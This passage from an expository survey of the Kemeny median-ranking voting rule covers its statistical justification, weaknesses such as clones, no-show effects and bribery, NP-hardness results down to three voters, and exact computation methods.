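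The Young–Levenglick theorem is therefore more persuasive if the group needs a ranking. If it only needs a winner, the voters probably care whether two districts that elect the same candidate can elect a different one when their votes are combined, and the Kemeny rule allows this. Even for rankings, the consistency condition applies only when the two groups share a consensus ranking, and with many candidates they usually won't.

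### The most likely true order

The second argument treats ballots as evidence. Young's example is a committee that wants to reduce crime and has to rank three policies: hiring more police (A), lengthening prison sentences (B) and training former prisoners (C). The members share the same aim, and there is a fact about which policy works best, but they can misjudge it.

In the usual version of Condorcet's model, voters judge each pair correctly with the same probability p, above one half, and start again if they produce a cycle. All the judgements are independent. With φ = (1 − p)/p as before, the probability of a ballot at disagreement distance d from the true order is

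φᵈ / Z, where Z = (1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²) … (1 + φ + … + φᵐ⁻¹)

for m candidates. Statisticians call this the *Mallows model*, after Colin Mallows, who introduced it in 1957. If p = 0.6, then φ = 2/3, and with four candidates Z is about 8.47. A voter then submits the true order with a probability of 11.8 per cent, each of the three rankings one swap away with 7.9 per cent, and the exact reverse with 1 per cent.

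Multiplying the probabilities of the ballots adds their exponents, so the probability of a whole profile is φ to the power of the total distance, divided by Zⁿ for n voters. Since φ is less than 1 and Z doesn't depend on the true order, the profile is most probable when the true order has the smallest total distance to the ballots. A median ranking is therefore a maximum likelihood estimate of the true order, whatever the value of p.

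If the committee's votes are those of Condorcet's sixty voters, BCA agrees with 104 of the 180 pairwise judgements and ABC with 100. If each judgement is correct with probability p = 0.6, these votes are 1.5⁴, or about 5, times as probable when the true order is BCA as when it is ABC. For the seven voters (three cbad, two badc, two adcb), cbad has a total distance of 14 and badc 15, so the votes are 1.5 times as probable when the true order is cbad as when it is badc.

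The argument extends to voters who are not equally reliable if each ballot is weighted by log(p/(1 − p)), using that voter's own p. In Young's example of a central bank, two members are right 90 per cent of the time and three are right 60 per cent of the time. Each of the first two should have about 5.4 times as many votes as each of the other three, but ignoring those three would waste information.

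The assumptions are easy to criticise. Voters who read the same newspapers make the same mistakes, and two nearly equal candidates are harder to compare than the best and the worst. Young admits that the realism of the independence assumptions can be questioned, but defends them because they simplify the calculations. The assumptions also affect which ranking is most likely to be true. If each voter either knew the exact true order or submitted a ranking at random, the most likely true order would be the most common ballot, however far it was from the rest. The argument therefore shows that the Kemeny rule is right for one plausible kind of error.

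This argument also assumes that a true order exists. When voters disagree because they have different values, Young relies instead on Kemeny's original idea of the median as a compromise. Both views lead to the same rule, which Young counts in its favour.

### The most likely best candidate

The top candidate in the most likely ranking is not always the candidate most likely to be the best, as Young pointed out in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*. The probability that a candidate is the best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings with that candidate on top, so many moderately likely rankings can outweigh a single very likely one.

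The table applies the Mallows model to the seven voters, assuming that all 24 orders were equally likely before the vote.

| Chance of judging a pair correctly | a is best | b is best | c is best | d is best | cbad is the true order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8.7% | 28.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 60.1% |
| 60% | 27.8% | 35.6% | 35.0% | 1.6% | 23.9% |
| 55% | 31.8% | 31.7% | 28.7% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
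| 51% | 27.3% | 26.5% | 25.5% | 20.7% | 5.4% |

The ranking cbad is the most likely in every row, but c is the most likely best candidate only if the voters are right more than about 60.5 per cent of the time. With p = 0.6, b is slightly more likely than c to be the best, and below about 55.1 per cent a is the most likely.

Procaccia and colleagues proved that the most likely best candidate is a Borda winner when p is close to one half. In that case φ is close to 1, and φᵗ falls almost linearly as the total distance t grows, so the most likely best candidate is the one with the lowest *average* total distance over the rankings that put it on top. Across all the rankings with x on top, each pair that does not involve x appears equally often in either order, so these pairs add the same amount to the average for every x. The rest of the average is the number of times a voter ranks another candidate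 above x, which is smallest for the candidate with the highest Borda score. For the seven voters, the average is 18.5 with a on top, 19.5 with b, 20.5 with c and 25.5 with d.

The statistical argument supports the Kemeny rule for estimating the correct order. A committee that wants only the best option and doubts its members' judgement has a better case for the Borda rule. The last column also gives a reason not to trust the whole ranking, since the best estimate is wrong more than three times out of four when p = 0.6.

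### Irrelevant candidates

In *Medians of Binary Relations*, Wakabayashi notes that Fishburn (1977), Barthélemy and Monjardet (1988) and others have pointed out defects in the median approach, but adds that every consensus procedure has defects. One defect, which follows from Arrow's theorem, is that the order of two candidates can depend on a third. In the seven-voter election, for example, c drops from first place to last when b withdraws.

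Young replies that the Kemeny rule keeps as much independence as one can reasonably hope for. Any run of consecutive candidates in a median ranking is still in a median order if the others withdraw. Young calls this interval property *local independence of irrelevant alternatives*. So nobody can rearrange the leaders by nominating hopeless candidates who end up below them, or attractive but impossible ones who end up above them.

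Under the Borda rule, by contrast, adding weaker candidates can change the order of the stronger ones. In an example of Young's with 100 voters, a beats b by 51 to 49 and c by 54 to 46, and b beats c by 68 to 32. With only these three candidates, the Borda order is bac. When three more candidates join, each of whom loses to a, b and c, the Borda order of the original three becomes cab. The median ranking has abc at the top in both cases.

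Young proves that the Kemeny rule is the only rule that satisfies local independence, treats voters alike, treats candidates alike, respects unanimous preferences and is consistent. He also calls it the only *reasonable* rule with local independence, which is too strong, because Ranked Pairs also satisfies local independence when there are no ties, though it is not consistent.

Local independence does not cover candidates in the middle, such as b in the seven-voter election.

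### Near-copies of a candidate

A candidate in the middle can do harm even if it is almost identical to another candidate. Suppose the committee on crime splits the option of longer prison sentences into two versions, B and B′, and all sixty voters rank B′ immediately below B without changing the order of the other options.

Before the split, the median ranking was BCA because A's majority of 6 over B was the smallest in the cycle. Now A also beats B′ by 6, so ranking both versions of B above A overrules majorities totalling 12, while ranking A first overrules only C's majority of 10 over A. The median ranking becomes ABB′C, and hiring more police wins because longer sentences appeared on the ballot twice.

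This is a serious weakness wherever anyone can add options to the ballot. It arises because the method adds up margins, so the 33 voters who prefer A to B now count twice. Ranked Pairs compares margins one at a time and gives BCA with B′ after B. A defender of the statistical argument can reply that the model doesn't apply to copies, because it assumes independent errors, and a voter who misjudges A against B will almost certainly misjudge A against B′ too. This explains the failure, but to avoid it somebody would still have to merge the copies before the count and decide how similar two options must be to qualify as copies.

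### Harm from turning out to vote

A voter can sometimes get a better winner by abstaining. For example, four voters might submit the rankings cbad, badc, adcb and dcba. These are the four rotations of one ranking, so all four are medians, each with a different winner, and a tie-break must choose one. If it chooses dcba, the winner is d, the cbad voter's last choice. Without that voter, the other three ballots have the unique median adcb, so the winner is a, whom the voter prefers to d. By symmetry, whichever winner the tie-break chooses, one voter would have done better to abstain.

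Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found this four-voter case using a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true. With four candidates, some way of choosing among the Kemeny winners avoids the paradox when there are up to three voters, but none does when there are four or more.

The Kemeny rule shares this difficulty with other majority rules. Hervé Moulin proved that with at least four candidates and 25 voters, every rule that elects a candidate who beats all the others, whenever there is one, sometimes rewards abstention. Brandt and colleagues lowered the number of voters to 12 and showed that with four candidates and 11 voters, at least one such rule avoids the paradox. Small committees could therefore avoid it with another majority rule, but not with the Kemeny rule.

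If voters care about the whole ranking, a good reply is that voting never moves the result further from one's own ballot, however ties are broken. Let M be the consensus ranking without a certain voter and M′ the one with that voter. Over the other ballots, the total distance of M′ is at least as large as that of M. When the voter's ballot is added, the total for M′ is no larger than that for M, so this ballot must be at least as close to M′ as to M. In the four-voter example, voting gives the cbad voter a worse winner but a closer ranking, since the result is dcba, at distance 3 from the ballot, instead of adcb, at distance 4.

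### Manipulation and bribery

Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the honest ballots are two abc, three bac and two cab. Then a beats b by 4 to 3 and c by 5 to 2, so a wins. If the three bac voters all submit bca instead, c beats a by 5 to 2, which creates a cycle. The smallest majority in the cycle is a's 4 to 3 over b, so the median ranking is bca and their favourite, b, wins. These voters changed the result by moving a below c, which they like less, while still ranking b above a.

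Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that under every rule that picks a single winner, a voter can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, provided at least three candidates can win and no voter is a dictator. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures the benefit of a lie against that of extra copies of the voter's honest ballot. Under any rule that treats voters alike and always elects a candidate who beats all the others head-to-head, a single lie can be worth at least (n − 1)/2 extra votes when the number of voters n is odd, or 50 votes when n is 101. This result applies to the Kemeny rule with a fixed tie-break between candidates, but it describes a worst case, and a voter would need to know the other ballots very well to exploit it.

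A briber pays other people to change their ballots. In the seven-voter election, a briber can change the median by paying one cbad voter to swap their top two candidates and submit bcad. The margin of c over b then falls from 3 to 1. The ranking badc now overrules one margin of 1, while cbad still overrules two, so badc becomes the unique median and c drops from first place to last.

Elections with large margins are much safer from bribery. Changing one ballot shifts any margin by at most 2, so if a candidate beats every other candidate by more than 2k votes, bribing k voters cannot change the winner. Elections are vulnerable when majority preferences form a cycle and two very different rankings have nearly the same total distance.

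### Ties between very different rankings

Another objection, which stems from the same sensitivity, is that tied medians can differ almost completely. In the four-voter profile of rotations, each candidate is first in one median and last in another, and no pair of candidates is in the same order in all four medians.

One reply is that the ballots really are that evenly balanced, and a single answer would obscure this. But an election usually needs one answer, and in a profile with this much symmetry, any rule that selects a single ranking must favour some voter or some candidate. The Young–Levenglick theorem is about the rule that returns the whole median set, so it does not justify any particular tie-break. It is sensible to fix a secondary criterion in advance, such as the smallest distance to the least satisfied voter, and to draw lots if a tie remains.

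Exact ties should be rare in large electorates, but near-ties raise a similar problem. The seven voters have a unique median, cbad, but the runner-up, badc, has only one more disagreement in total and puts c last instead of first. A report that gave only the winning ranking would hide this, so publishing the pairwise counts and the best few rankings would be more informative.

### Large majorities and minorities

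A median ranking always follows a unanimous preference between two candidates, but it can reverse a nearly unanimous one. Phung and Hamel prove that with m candidates, candidate x is sure to rank above candidate y if the fraction of voters who prefer x to y is more than 1 − 1/m. For ten candidates, this threshold is 90 per cent.

To see why, suppose a share s of the n voters prefer x to y, but a median ranking has y above x. Moving x up to just above y cannot reduce the total distance, and neither can moving y down to just below x. Together, these two facts mean that twice the margin of x over y is at most the sum, over every candidate z between them, of the margins of y over z and z over x. A voter who prefers x to y cannot agree with both "y over z" and "z over x", so such voters add nothing to the sum, while each of the others adds at most 2 for each z. There are at most m − 2 candidates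 in between, so

2(2s − 1)n ≤ 2(m − 2)(1 − s)n,

which simplifies to s ≤ 1 − 1/m.

Consistency shows that the threshold can't be any lower. Suppose a hundred voters rank ten candidates, and their ballots are the ten rotations of a ranking that starts with x and then y, with ten voters submitting each rotation. All ten rotations are medians. If one more voter submits the rotation with y first and x last, that ballot is the only median for the new voter alone and one of the medians for the other hundred. By consistency, it is the unique median for all 101 voters, and it ranks y above x even though 90 of them prefer x to y.

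This is less absurd than it looks. Each candidate beats the next one around the circle by about nine to one, so every ranking must overrule at least one majority of that size. A critic can fairly say that no method should produce a ranking from such ballots, but a method that must produce one cannot avoid overruling such a majority.

The complaint about minorities applies even without cycles. Suppose 60 voters submit pqrstu and 40 submit stupqr. The median ranking is pqrstu, the larger group's ranking, and the smaller group has no influence on it. If the purpose is to elect one winner, this is ordinary majority rule. But a shortlist of the top three would contain none of the smaller group's top three choices, even though that group makes up 40 per cent of the voters. The Squared Kemeny rule would mix the two groups' candidates.

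Young argues that giving distant ballots more influence creates its own injustice. In an example with 41 voters, 21 submit abc, 5 bca, 4 cab and 11 cba. The median ranking is abc, as the majority wants. Minimising the squared distances gives bac, although 25 of the 41 voters prefer a to b. The cba voters cause this change because their ballots are the furthest from the majority's. Their opinion about a and b gains weight because they also have an unusual opinion about c.

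## How hard it is to compute a median ranking

A computer can find the median ranking of ten candidates by checking all 3,628,800 rankings. With thirty candidates there are about 2.7 × 10³² rankings, far too many to check. No known method is fast for every profile, and there is strong evidence that no such method exists, even for three voters.

### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists call a method fast, or *polynomial-time*, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Counting the votes for every pair is fast because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, but listing all the rankings is not.

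The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check fast. One such question is whether any ranking has a total distance of at most b to the ballots. For the seven voters (three cbad, two badc, two adcb) and b = 14, the ranking cbad is a proof because its distances to the ballots add up to 14. A computer can add them up quickly even if the ranking was hard to find.

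A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. It is *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven.

The usual way to prove that a problem is hard is a *reduction*, which quickly translates a problem already known to be hard into the new one without changing the answer. A fast method for the new problem would then also solve the old one quickly.

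### From many voters to four

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding a median ranking is NP-hard when there is no limit on the number of voters. An election can represent any feedback arc set problem, which was already known to be hard. But the number of voters needed grows with the number of candidates, and some applications have few voters and many candidates. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who wanted to combine the results of several search engines, proved in 2001 that four voters are enough to make the problem hard. Therese Biedl and colleagues later repaired a small error in the proof.

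Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, give a short version. It replaces every arc from a to b with two arcs, from a to a new candidate p and from p to b. Deleting either half breaks the same cycles as deleting the original arc, so the smallest number of deletions stays the same. Four voters can always produce the new graph. For example, the cycle from a to b to c and back to a becomes a cycle through a, p, b, q, c and r, and these ballots produce it:

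- apbqcr
- crbqap
- rapbqc
- qcpbra

The top two ballots agree only on a over p, b over q and c over r. The bottom two agree only on p over b, q over c and r over a. Each of these six pairs therefore has a margin of 2, and all the other pairs tie.

For a larger graph, one ballot lists each original candidate followed by the new candidates on the arcs leaving it. A second ballot reverses the order of these groups and the order of the new candidates within each group. The other two ballots are built the same way from the arcs entering each candidate. Adding a ballot and its reverse changes no margin, so the problem is also hard for every even number of voters above four.

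### Why odd numbers were harder

The four-voter proof relies on ties to keep unwanted arcs out of the graph. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so the majority graph is a tournament, with an arc between every two candidates. A reduction must then ensure that the extra arcs do not affect the answer.

Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen asked in 1992 whether the feedback arc set problem is still NP-hard for tournaments. Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman found a randomized reduction, and Noga Alon removed the randomness in 2006, proving that it is. Vincent Conitzer published a more direct proof the same year, and Pierre Charbit, Stéphan Thomassé and Anders Yeo found another independently. These results show that finding a median ranking is NP-hard for an odd number of voters, but again the number of voters in the proofs grows with the number of candidates.

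A small electorate cannot produce every tournament. Three voters can produce any tournament on up to seven candidates, but not every tournament on eight. A counting argument shows that five voters cannot produce every tournament on 42 candidates, because there are 2⁸⁶¹ such tournaments and fewer ways, (42!)⁵, for five voters to fill in their ballots. Finding a specific tournament that five voters cannot produce is much harder. The one Bachmeier and colleagues constructed has more than 600 million candidates.

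They did show that seven voters can produce a slightly modified version of Conitzer's tournaments. One ballot gives every pair of candidates a margin of 1. Three pairs of ballots then correct the arcs that point the wrong way. The two ballots in each pair agree on the arcs to be reversed and disagree on everything else, so they reverse the margin of 1 on those arcs and leave the others unchanged. This proved hardness for every odd number of voters from seven up, leaving only three and five unresolved. The same approach could not work for three, because three voters cannot produce some simple examples of Conitzer's tournaments.

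### The proof for three voters

In July 2026, Peters proved that the problem is NP-complete for three voters, which settled a question Dwork and colleagues asked 25 years earlier. Péter Madarasi independently proved the same theorem in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. Adding two opposite ballots extends the result to five voters, so the problem is now known to be hard for every fixed number of voters from three up. With two voters it is easy, because either ballot is a median.

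Peters's reduction starts from *Max Cut*, the problem of deciding whether each point in a network of points and lines can be put on the left or the right so that at least k lines are *cut*, meaning that their ends are on different sides. The reduction numbers the points from 1 to n, adding unconnected points where necessary so that the numbers at the ends of every line differ by at least six and have a whole number halfway between them.

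Each point becomes six blocks, A to F, of M candidates each, where M is much larger than n. If one block beats another, every member of the first beats every member of the second. Earlier letters beat later ones, except that D beats A, E beats B, and F beats C.

These arcs include three cycles that have no arc in common: D–A–B, E–B–C and F–C–D. Any order of the blocks must therefore overrule at least three arcs. The cycles D–A–C, E–B–D and F–C–E also have no arc in common, so an order that overrules only three arcs must break all six cycles with them. Only two orders do so:

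- ABCDEF, which overrules D over A, E over B and F over C
- DAEBFC, which overrules B over D, C over D and C over E

The order ABCDEF means the point is on the left, and DAEBFC means it is on the right. Overruling one more arc between blocks would add M² to the total overruled margin, more than could be removed elsewhere. A median ranking must therefore use one of these two orders for every point. It must also keep the points in numerical order, because every block of a lower-numbered point beats every block of a higher-numbered one.

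So far, every choice of sides gives the same total. To make the total depend on the number of cut lines, the reduction adds two candidates for every line, ℓ and r. They have the following results against the blocks at the line's two ends:

| End of the line | Blocks that beat ℓ | Blocks that beat r |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-numbered point | A | A, B, E, F |
| Higher-numbered point | A, B, C, D, E | C, D |

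The arcs to the blocks of all the other points add least to the total distance when ℓ and r are placed among the blocks at one of the line's ends, and they add the same amount at either end. The rest of the distance depends on how many blocks at that end have arcs that the ranking contradicts. Suppose ℓ is at the lower-numbered end. If the point at that end is on the left, ℓ fits between A and B without contradicting any of these arcs. If the point is on the right, the order starts with D, then A. Since A beats ℓ and ℓ beats D, every position for ℓ contradicts the arcs of at least one block.

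The same check for the other positions gives the smallest possible numbers of overruled blocks:

| Sides of the line's ends | For ℓ | For r | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One left, one right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both right | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each cut line therefore reduces the total by M. The arcs among all the ℓ and r candidates add less than M altogether, so they cannot offset this reduction. The network has a cut of at least k lines exactly when some ranking's total is at or below a threshold calculated in advance.

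It remains to produce this tournament with three ballots. The voters order the six blocks of each point as follows:

- voter 1: AEFBCD
- voter 2: BDFACE
- voter 3: CDEABF

Voters 1 and 3 go through the points in numerical order, and voter 2 goes through them in reverse. Two of the three therefore put lower-numbered points first, as the tournament requires. Inside each block, voters 1 and 2 use the same order, and voter 3 reverses it.

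For each line, voter 1 inserts ℓ and r among the blocks of the lower-numbered end, in the order A ℓ E F B r C D. Voter 3 inserts them at the higher-numbered end, in the order C D r E A B ℓ F. Voter 2 inserts them halfway between the two ends, after B, D and F. At the lower-numbered end, voter 2 has ℓ and r above all six blocks and voter 3 has them below, so these two votes cancel and voter 1's order decides. In the same way, voter 3 decides at the higher-numbered end and voter 2 at the halfway point. This produces the required tournament, with every pair of candidates split 2 to 1.

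OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction. Peters then simplified it and used Claude models to help formalise it in the proof-checking language Lean.

Madarasi also starts from Max Cut and uses six blocks with two best orders, but needs only one extra candidate per line. He uses networks in which every point has exactly four lines. If X is the set of points on one side, the number of cut lines is

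4 × (points in X) − 2 × (lines with both ends in X),

because counting four lines for each point in X counts every line inside X twice, and none of those lines is cut. The choice of block order gives a saving for each point in X, and the extra candidate adds a penalty when both ends of its line are in X.

Both reductions produce very large elections. A network of ten points becomes an election with 461,320 candidates in Madarasi's version and almost 5 trillion in Peters's, which simplifies the proof by using a larger M than necessary. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows in the worst case, so it does not imply that the median is hard to find when three judges rank twenty competitors.

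### The two-thirds threshold

A median ranking can be hard to compute only when some majorities are fairly narrow. If more than two thirds of the voters agree on every pair, the majorities cannot form a cycle. Suppose they did, with x over y, y over z and z over x. Each ballot can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so n ballots can give at most 2n agreements. But three majorities of more than 2n/3 each would add up to more than 2n agreements.

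If, for every pair, more than two thirds of the voters prefer the same alternative, the majority relation is a ranking and the unique median, so it can be found by counting the votes for each pair. The condition requires a majority of at least 4 to 1 on every pair with five voters, 5 to 2 with seven, and 67 to 33 with a hundred.

It was already known that majority preferences contain no cycles when every majority exceeds two thirds. Madarasi proves that this threshold for efficient computation cannot be lowered unless P = NP. The problem is already NP-complete for his three-voter profiles, in which every majority is exactly two thirds. Duplicating each ballot gives six voters and majorities of 4 to 2, while adding two opposite ballots to the original three gives five voters and majorities of 3 to 2. Neither change affects which rankings are medians, so these cases are hard too.

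With four voters and no ties, every majority is 3 to 1 or 4 to 0. Both are above two thirds, so the median is easy to find. The four-voter proof therefore had to involve ties. Four is the only number of voters above two for which ruling out ties makes the problem easy.

Many profiles below the threshold are also easy. Single-peaked ballots, for example, never produce a majority cycle, even when the majorities are narrow. But relaxing that condition slightly can make the problem NP-hard again. Bruno Escoffier, Olivier Spanjaard and Magdaléna Tydrichová proved in 2022 that this happens when voters and candidates are points on a plane instead of a line and each voter prefers nearer candidates.

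### Finding the winner and checking a result

Deciding whether a given candidate comes first in some median ranking appears to be even harder than the problems in NP, even though the rest of the ranking isn't needed. A ranking with the candidate on top is not enough proof, because one must also show that no other ranking has a smaller total distance.

The class Θ₂, or *Theta-2*, describes this difficulty. It contains the questions that a fast method could answer by sending a single list of queries to a hypothetical oracle that instantly answers any question in NP. Because the queries are sent together, none can depend on the answer to another. To find out whether b wins, the method would ask, for every number t, whether any ranking has a total distance of at most t, and whether any ranking with b on top does. The answers give the smallest total in each case, and b wins if the two are equal.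 For the seven voters, they are 14 and 15, so b does not win.

Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that the winner problem for the Kemeny rule is Θ₂-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. In *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe had already proved the same for a rule that Lewis Carroll proposed in 1876, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest changes to voters' preferences to beat all the others. It follows that neither problem is NP-complete unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger classes built on NP, collapses to a finite number of levels. Most computer scientists think this unlikely.

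Lampis (2021) showed in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* that the winner problem for the Slater rule is Θ₂-complete even with seven voters, and the same proof covers the Kemeny rule. Peters thought three voters would probably be enough, and Madarasi proved that they are. Deciding whether one candidate is above another in some median, or in every median, is equally hard.

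Checking a proposed median is difficult for a different reason. A ranking with a smaller total distance proves that a proposal is wrong, but there may be no short proof that a correct proposal is right. Questions whose "no" answers have easily checked proofs form the class *coNP*, and Zack Fitzsimmons and Edith Hemaspaandra proved in 2021 that checking a median is coNP-complete. Madarasi shows that this is still true with three voters, and also when the question is whether the proposal is the only median.

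For the seven voters, two cycles were enough to prove that cbad is the median. But unless NP = coNP, no system of short proofs works for every profile. In a public election, an official might therefore announce the correct ranking and have no practical way to prove it to a sceptical loser.

### Other rules and other distances

The three-voter theorem also applies to related problems. In the Mallows model, the most likely true order is a median ranking, so finding it from three ballots is NP-hard. In both reductions, the voters split 2 to 1 on every pair, so every margin is 1 and the Slater and Kemeny rules give the same rankings. The Slater rule is therefore also hard for three voters.

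For the centre rule, which minimises the largest distance to any ballot, a construction by Biedl and colleagues turns the sum of three distances into a maximum. Suppose the three original ballots are P, Q and R. Make three copies of the candidates, and let the new ballots rank the copies one after another in these orders:

| New ballot | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Q | R |
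| 2 | Q | R | P |
| 3 | R | P | Q |

If K is the smallest total distance to P, Q and R, any ranking has a total distance to the three new ballots of at least K within each copy, and so at least 3K overall. At least one of the new ballots is therefore at distance K or more. Ordering every copy by the same median of P, Q and R puts all three ballots at distance exactly K, so K is the smallest possible radius. For the ballots xyz, yzx and zxy, K is 4, so the radius of the nine-candidate profile is also 4.

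The same construction works for the Squared Kemeny rule. If three distances add up to at least 3K, their squares add up to at least 3K², and the ranking just described attains this bound. Both rules are therefore NP-hard for three voters, while the earlier proofs needed four. With two voters the centre rule is easy to compute, because a ranking halfway along a shortest path of swaps between the ballots is a solution.

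Peters lists some further consequences. A ranking is *popular* if no other ranking is closer to the ballots of a majority of the voters. Unless P = NP, no fast method can always decide whether a popular ranking exists, even for four or five voters. Finding the smallest number of swaps that would make a profile single-peaked is also now known to be hard for six voters, down from eight.

Using other kinds of ballot or outcome seldom makes the problem easier. Monjardet and colleagues note that finding medians is NP-hard for many types of relation, apart from some fairly obvious cases. Zwicker adds that the problem remains just as hard if voters sort the candidates into three or more levels but the outcome must still be a full ranking.

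A different distance can make medians easier to find. Footrule medians are easy to find for any number of voters. The *Ulam distance*, which counts how many candidates one must take out and reinsert to turn one ranking into another, is intermediate in difficulty. There is a fast method for three rankings, but *Ulam Median is NP-hard for Four Permutations* (Habib, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard for four. Even getting within 2.9 per cent of the smallest total is NP-hard for four rankings, according to *Ulam Rank Aggregation Is Hard to Approximate for Four Rankings* (2026).

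### What is still open

All these hardness results would lose their practical meaning if P = NP, which is still an open question. If P ≠ NP, the known results settle which fixed numbers of voters make the Kemeny rule hard to compute.

When majorities exceed two thirds, the majority ranking minimises the sum of the distances, but it need not minimise the largest distance, as the centre rule does, or the sum of the squared distances, as Squared Kemeny does. Madarasi therefore leaves open whether these two rules have a similar threshold.

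Researchers do not fully know which tournaments a few voters can produce. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) returns to this question, which matters because a proof of hardness for a small number of voters works only if that many voters can produce the tournaments used in the proof.

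## Exact and approximate methods of computation

The hardness results apply to worst-case profiles. For many other profiles, quick checks determine most of the median ranking, and an exact method can find the rest. When the exact method takes too long, one can accept a ranking whose total distance is slightly above the minimum.

### Splitting the candidates

If every member of a group beats every candidate outside it, the group comes first in every median ranking. One can therefore find a median ranking of the group and another of the remaining candidates, then put the first above the second. If twenty candidates split this way into two groups of ten, there are about 7.3 million rankings to check instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

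To find the splits, one lists the candidates from most pairwise wins to fewest. If k of the m candidates beat all the others, each of the k has at least m − k wins and every other candidate has at most m − k − 1, so the split separates the top k candidates in the list from the rest. The seven-voter profile (three cbad, two badc, two adcb) has no split, because its majority cycle passes through all four candidates.

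Betzler and colleagues' *three-quarters majority rule* applies when there is a candidate x such that, for every other candidate, at least three quarters of the voters agree on whether x ranks above or below that candidate. Let U be the set of candidates these majorities put above x, and L the set they put below. For any u in U and l in L, at most a quarter of the voters put x above u and at most a quarter put l above x, so at least half rank u above x and x above l. Every member of U therefore beats or ties every member of L.

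Rearranging any ranking into U, then x, then L, while keeping the order inside each group, cannot increase the distance from comparisons between U and L. It lowers the total distance if x was on the wrong side of any member of U or L, so every median has x between the two groups. If all the shares are above three quarters, every member of U beats every member of L by a strict majority and the splitting rule finds the same division, so the three-quarters rule adds something only when there are ties.

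Phung and Hamel lowered the threshold slightly for small elections, to 72.8 per cent for six candidates and 74.4 per cent for twenty. Under the 3-wise distance, the three-quarters rule does not hold in general with six or more candidates.

### Settling single pairs

Other rules settle the order of two candidates without splitting the rest. Suppose a median puts y above x, although a majority prefers x. As in the proof of the 1 − 1/m threshold, one can move y down to just below x, or x up to just above y. Both moves gain the margin of x over y, but the first loses the margins of y over the candidates in between, and the second loses those candidates' margins over x. If one of these moves reduces the total distance whichever candidates are in between, no median can have y above x.

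Checking every set of candidates that might lie in between would take too long. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation*, use a stricter condition that is quick to check. It requires some number α between 0 and 1 for which

w(x, y) > the sum of max(0, α w(y, z) + (1 − α) w(z, x)),

where z runs over the candidates that might lie between y and x. The condition makes a weighted average of the two moves' net gains positive, so at least one of the moves must reduce the total distance. Each settled pair then removes candidates from the sums for other pairs, so it pays to repeat the check until nothing changes. The *Major Order Theorem*, which Milosz and Hamel proved in 2020, is the case α = ½.

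For the seven voters, α = ½ settles the order b, a, d, but not the place of c. Either a or d might lie between b and c. Each contributes (3 + 1)/2 = 2 to the sum, and the total of 4 is more than c's margin of 3 over b. With α = 0, each contributes only its margin over c, which is 1. The total of 2 is less than 3, so c is above b in every median. This fixes the whole ranking as cbad without any search.

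The next table gives averages over 100 random profiles per row, each with 500 candidates and ten voters. Phung and Hamel drew the ballots from the Mallows model.

| Chance of judging a pair correctly | Pairs settled | Largest group, splitting alone | Largest group, using the settled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.1% | 99.7% | 27 | 16 |
| 54.1% | 99.2% | 206 | 58 |
| 52.6% | 98.3% | 484 | 272 |
| 51.3% | 94.5% | 500 | 499 |

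Settling the pairs took less than half a second on average on a laptop. The method is limited because, as the last row shows, the unsettled pairs can link nearly all the candidates into a single group even when 94.5 per cent of the pairs are settled.

### Integer programming

The most widely used exact method is the 0-1 programme. With 100 candidates it has 970,200 transitivity constraints, but most of them make no difference to the answer. A solver can start without them, find the best solution, add the constraints that this solution violates, and repeat. To keep each round fast, it lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1. The minimum it finds is a lower bound on the total distance, and if the final values are all 0 or 1, they give a median ranking. Otherwise the solver picks a variable with a fractional value and tries 0 and 1 in turn. Martin Grötschel, Michael Jünger and Gerhard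 Reinelt developed this approach for input-output tables in 1984.

For the seven voters, the first round returns the majority tournament, with a total distance of 12. It contains two cycles of three, both using c's victory over b. The solver adds one constraint for each cycle. If it overruled a fraction f of c's victory over b, it would still have to overrule 1 − f of a's victory over c and 1 − f of d's. The added distance is

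3f + (1 − f) + (1 − f) = 2 + f,

which is smallest at f = 0. The second round therefore returns cbad, with a total distance of 14. Two of the 24 transitivity constraints were enough.

Settled pairs help here too, because each one turns a variable into a constant. Phung and Hamel tested this on 2,400 random profiles of 100 candidates and 5 to 20 voters, with a limit of five minutes each. They compared two setups of the commercial solver Gurobi. The first used normal settings after splitting the problem, and the second used a stripped-down Gurobi that was also given the settled pairs. When voters were right on 52.6 or 54.1 per cent of pairs, the second setup was 100 to 600 times faster on average. At 50.5 per cent, where the ballots are almost random, it was 1.5 to 6 times faster. Only four profiles exceeded the limit, all with five voters and almost random ballots.

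They also ran the method on all the complete rankings without ties in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Four profiles took more than five minutes, and each had a group of more than 200 candidates that splitting could not break up. Such solvers calculate with rounded numbers and can return a ranking slightly worse than the median, whereas the pair rule needs only whole-number arithmetic.

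### Branch and bound

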